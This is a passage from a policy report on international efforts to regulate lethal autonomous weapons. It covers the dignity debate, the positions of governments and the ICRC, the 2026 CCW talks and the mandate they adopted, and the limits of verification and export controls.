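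Critics reply that war already kills people in undignified ways. An artillery crew never sees the people it hits, and a soldier who shoots out of hatred does not respect his victim's dignity. The villagers might prefer a machine that wrongly attacks one house in a hundred to a frightened pilot who wrongly attacks two. On this view, a ban would let more people die in order to uphold a principle about how they should be killed.

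Supporters of the objection can answer that the artillery crew's commander at least decided there was a reason to fire there. But a commander also decides to send an autonomous drone to a particular wood, so the difference is one of degree. It is greatest for a weapon that searches for people and smallest for one that attacks missiles. Supporters should also admit that if machines really did halve the number of civilians killed, more civilians would die if armies refused to use them.

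Error rates can't settle this dispute, because it isn't about how many people die. The objection is consistent with the law of war, which bans lasers designed to blind soldiers even though it allows the same soldiers to be killed. Public opinion only partly supports the objection. In a 2021 Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of people in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, but Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans opposed them less when told the weapons could protect American troops.

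### What governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict or limit, and autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests banning any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

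The ICRC would limit all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This excludes objects that become military only through their use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it could be back on its school route by the time a drone arrives. An army couldn't send autonomous drones to hunt for propane tanks. It could still use them against battle tanks, whose crews might be trying to surrender, so the proposal would reduce the danger to people but not remove it.

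The ban on targeting people has a military drawback. An outnumbered army might want drones that can attack infantry under heavy jamming when it has no fibre-optic cable or pilots to spare. But the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police might adopt the weapons and armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

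The United States thinks the existing rules are enough. In 2017 the US Department of Defense published a paper that called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding treaty, because states still appeared to disagree about basic points. An American paper dated 4 November 2026 proposes a non-binding instrument instead. It argues that states could adopt such a text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

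Treaty supporters accept that the law already applies, but argue that it is too general because it doesn't define how much checking is "feasible" for a drone without a link, or how large a search area may be. A non-binding text could cover these details sooner than a treaty, and governments that would refuse a treaty might accept it. But a government that ignored the text would break no legal duty, so its effect would depend on the restraint of the armies that use these weapons most.

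Russia takes a similar view on binding rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records a Russian delegate saying he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or bans. The delegate, who did not mention the strike on Zaporizhzhia, said that autonomous weapons had advantages for complying with the law of war. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

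China's position is less clear. At the same meeting it supported developing new rules, provided states agree on them by consensus, but it abstained in the October vote. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that it supported a ban on use only. A 2022 Chinese paper described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover hardly any existing drones. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

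Israel has long argued in the UN talks that existing law is adequate and that states should keep an open mind about the benefits of autonomy. India also helped to block treaty negotiations in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, arguing that the subject belonged in the CCW. It was not among the five states that opposed the October 2026 resolution, so its position may have softened.

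Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Some governments fall between support and opposition. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons without any human involvement, but preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. In a September statement, Britain praised the CCW and asked for a way forward with broad support, but did not mention a treaty.

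### The talks of 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, which add separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after years of discussion, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. Three diplomats told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt that day. The text was not public when Arab News published *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists the final report among the group's documents.

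日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the text. The text describes a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without operator intervention and may cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and time. It calls for responsible human command and suitable limits on target types, area and duration. People should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should guard against biased data and automation bias, and can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

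The exclusion clearly covers a drone whose pilot marks a vehicle and lets software fly the last few hundred metres. It less clearly covers the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose operators reportedly chose the petrol station and left the software to choose the exact object there. Russia could argue that the station was the specific target, so the drone fell outside the description. A binding text would need to define how narrowly a person must choose the target.

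The September text is also weaker than the July draft, which banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users couldn't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC later complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was missing from the final version. Austria said in September that important paragraphs had been cut and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The rule limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature had been dropped before the July draft.

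On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December, and it does not appear to have voted on this one by the end of November.

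The vote shows strong support for negotiations, but it is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because an instrument can be non-binding. During the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported a lower number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ninety-eight states would still be more than half of the CCW's members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority couldn't force a decision.

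The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Delegates had several proposals in front of them:

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
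| Alternative in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the members' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

The mandate requires the experts to "elaborate" a text by consensus and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. It avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Delegates could not agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

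Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and told A News that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. 日本時事新聞 points out that the mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements, not an instrument. But the governments that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

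Supporters have two ways around a veto. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which the UN must convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority of the CCW's members, now at least 65, agree to hold it. All states could attend. Opponents could still argue that the conference must adopt the protocol by consensus, since Article 8 says only that the conference may "agree" on a protocol. The other way is to negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

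### Could anyone enforce a ban?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to rely mostly on evidence from their use. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but permitted and banned drones may differ only in software, which could be changed after the inspection.

Wreckage can provide some evidence if the computer survives and specialists can read its code, as in Zaporizhzhia. How much it proves depends on the wording of the ban. If a treaty bans only the use of software to select human targets, investigators must show what happened on a particular flight. If it also bans making or carrying software with that ability, a recovered target list that includes "person" is itself evidence of a violation.

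Logs would be better evidence, but armies don't want to publish records of their attacks. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that after each attack an army should seal its record and give an international body only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If someone later accused the army of a banned attack, it could show the record to inspectors, who would check that it matched the fingerprint. This would reveal later tampering, but not a record that was false from the start or an attack that nobody logged. It also requires the army's cooperation, so it would mainly help honest states to clear themselves.

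Export controls work best on equipment that few companies make and few civilians need. The Nvidia modules found in Russian drones are small, cheap and sold for ordinary robots, and they reached Russia despite American restrictions. Developers can also adapt publicly available detection software. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), says individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons. Controls could still slow the spread of finished long-range drones and tested military guidance modules, which are much harder to make well than a home-made drone.

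The landmine treaty shows that a ban can have an effect even without the largest military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined, but the treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly disappeared. Recorded casualties fell by more than half over roughly the first 15 years, though the end of several wars also helped. Even the United States almost stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades, which is good evidence that stigma can influence a government that hasn't signed the treaty.

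The precedent set by the landmine and cluster-munition treaties has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025, and by early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty. States that fear an invasion may be just as unwilling to give up autonomous drones, particularly if they expect the invader to use them. Stigma also depends on people recognising the weapon, which is harder with autonomous drones than with landmines because a photograph of a drone doesn't show whether a person or software chose its target.

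The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a more hopeful comparison. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but allows those that armies use to measure distance or guide bombs, so it too separates similar devices by what they are designed to do. It had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But armies did not yet rely on the weapon they gave up, whereas thousands of drones in Ukraine already carry much of the hardware an autonomous weapon needs.
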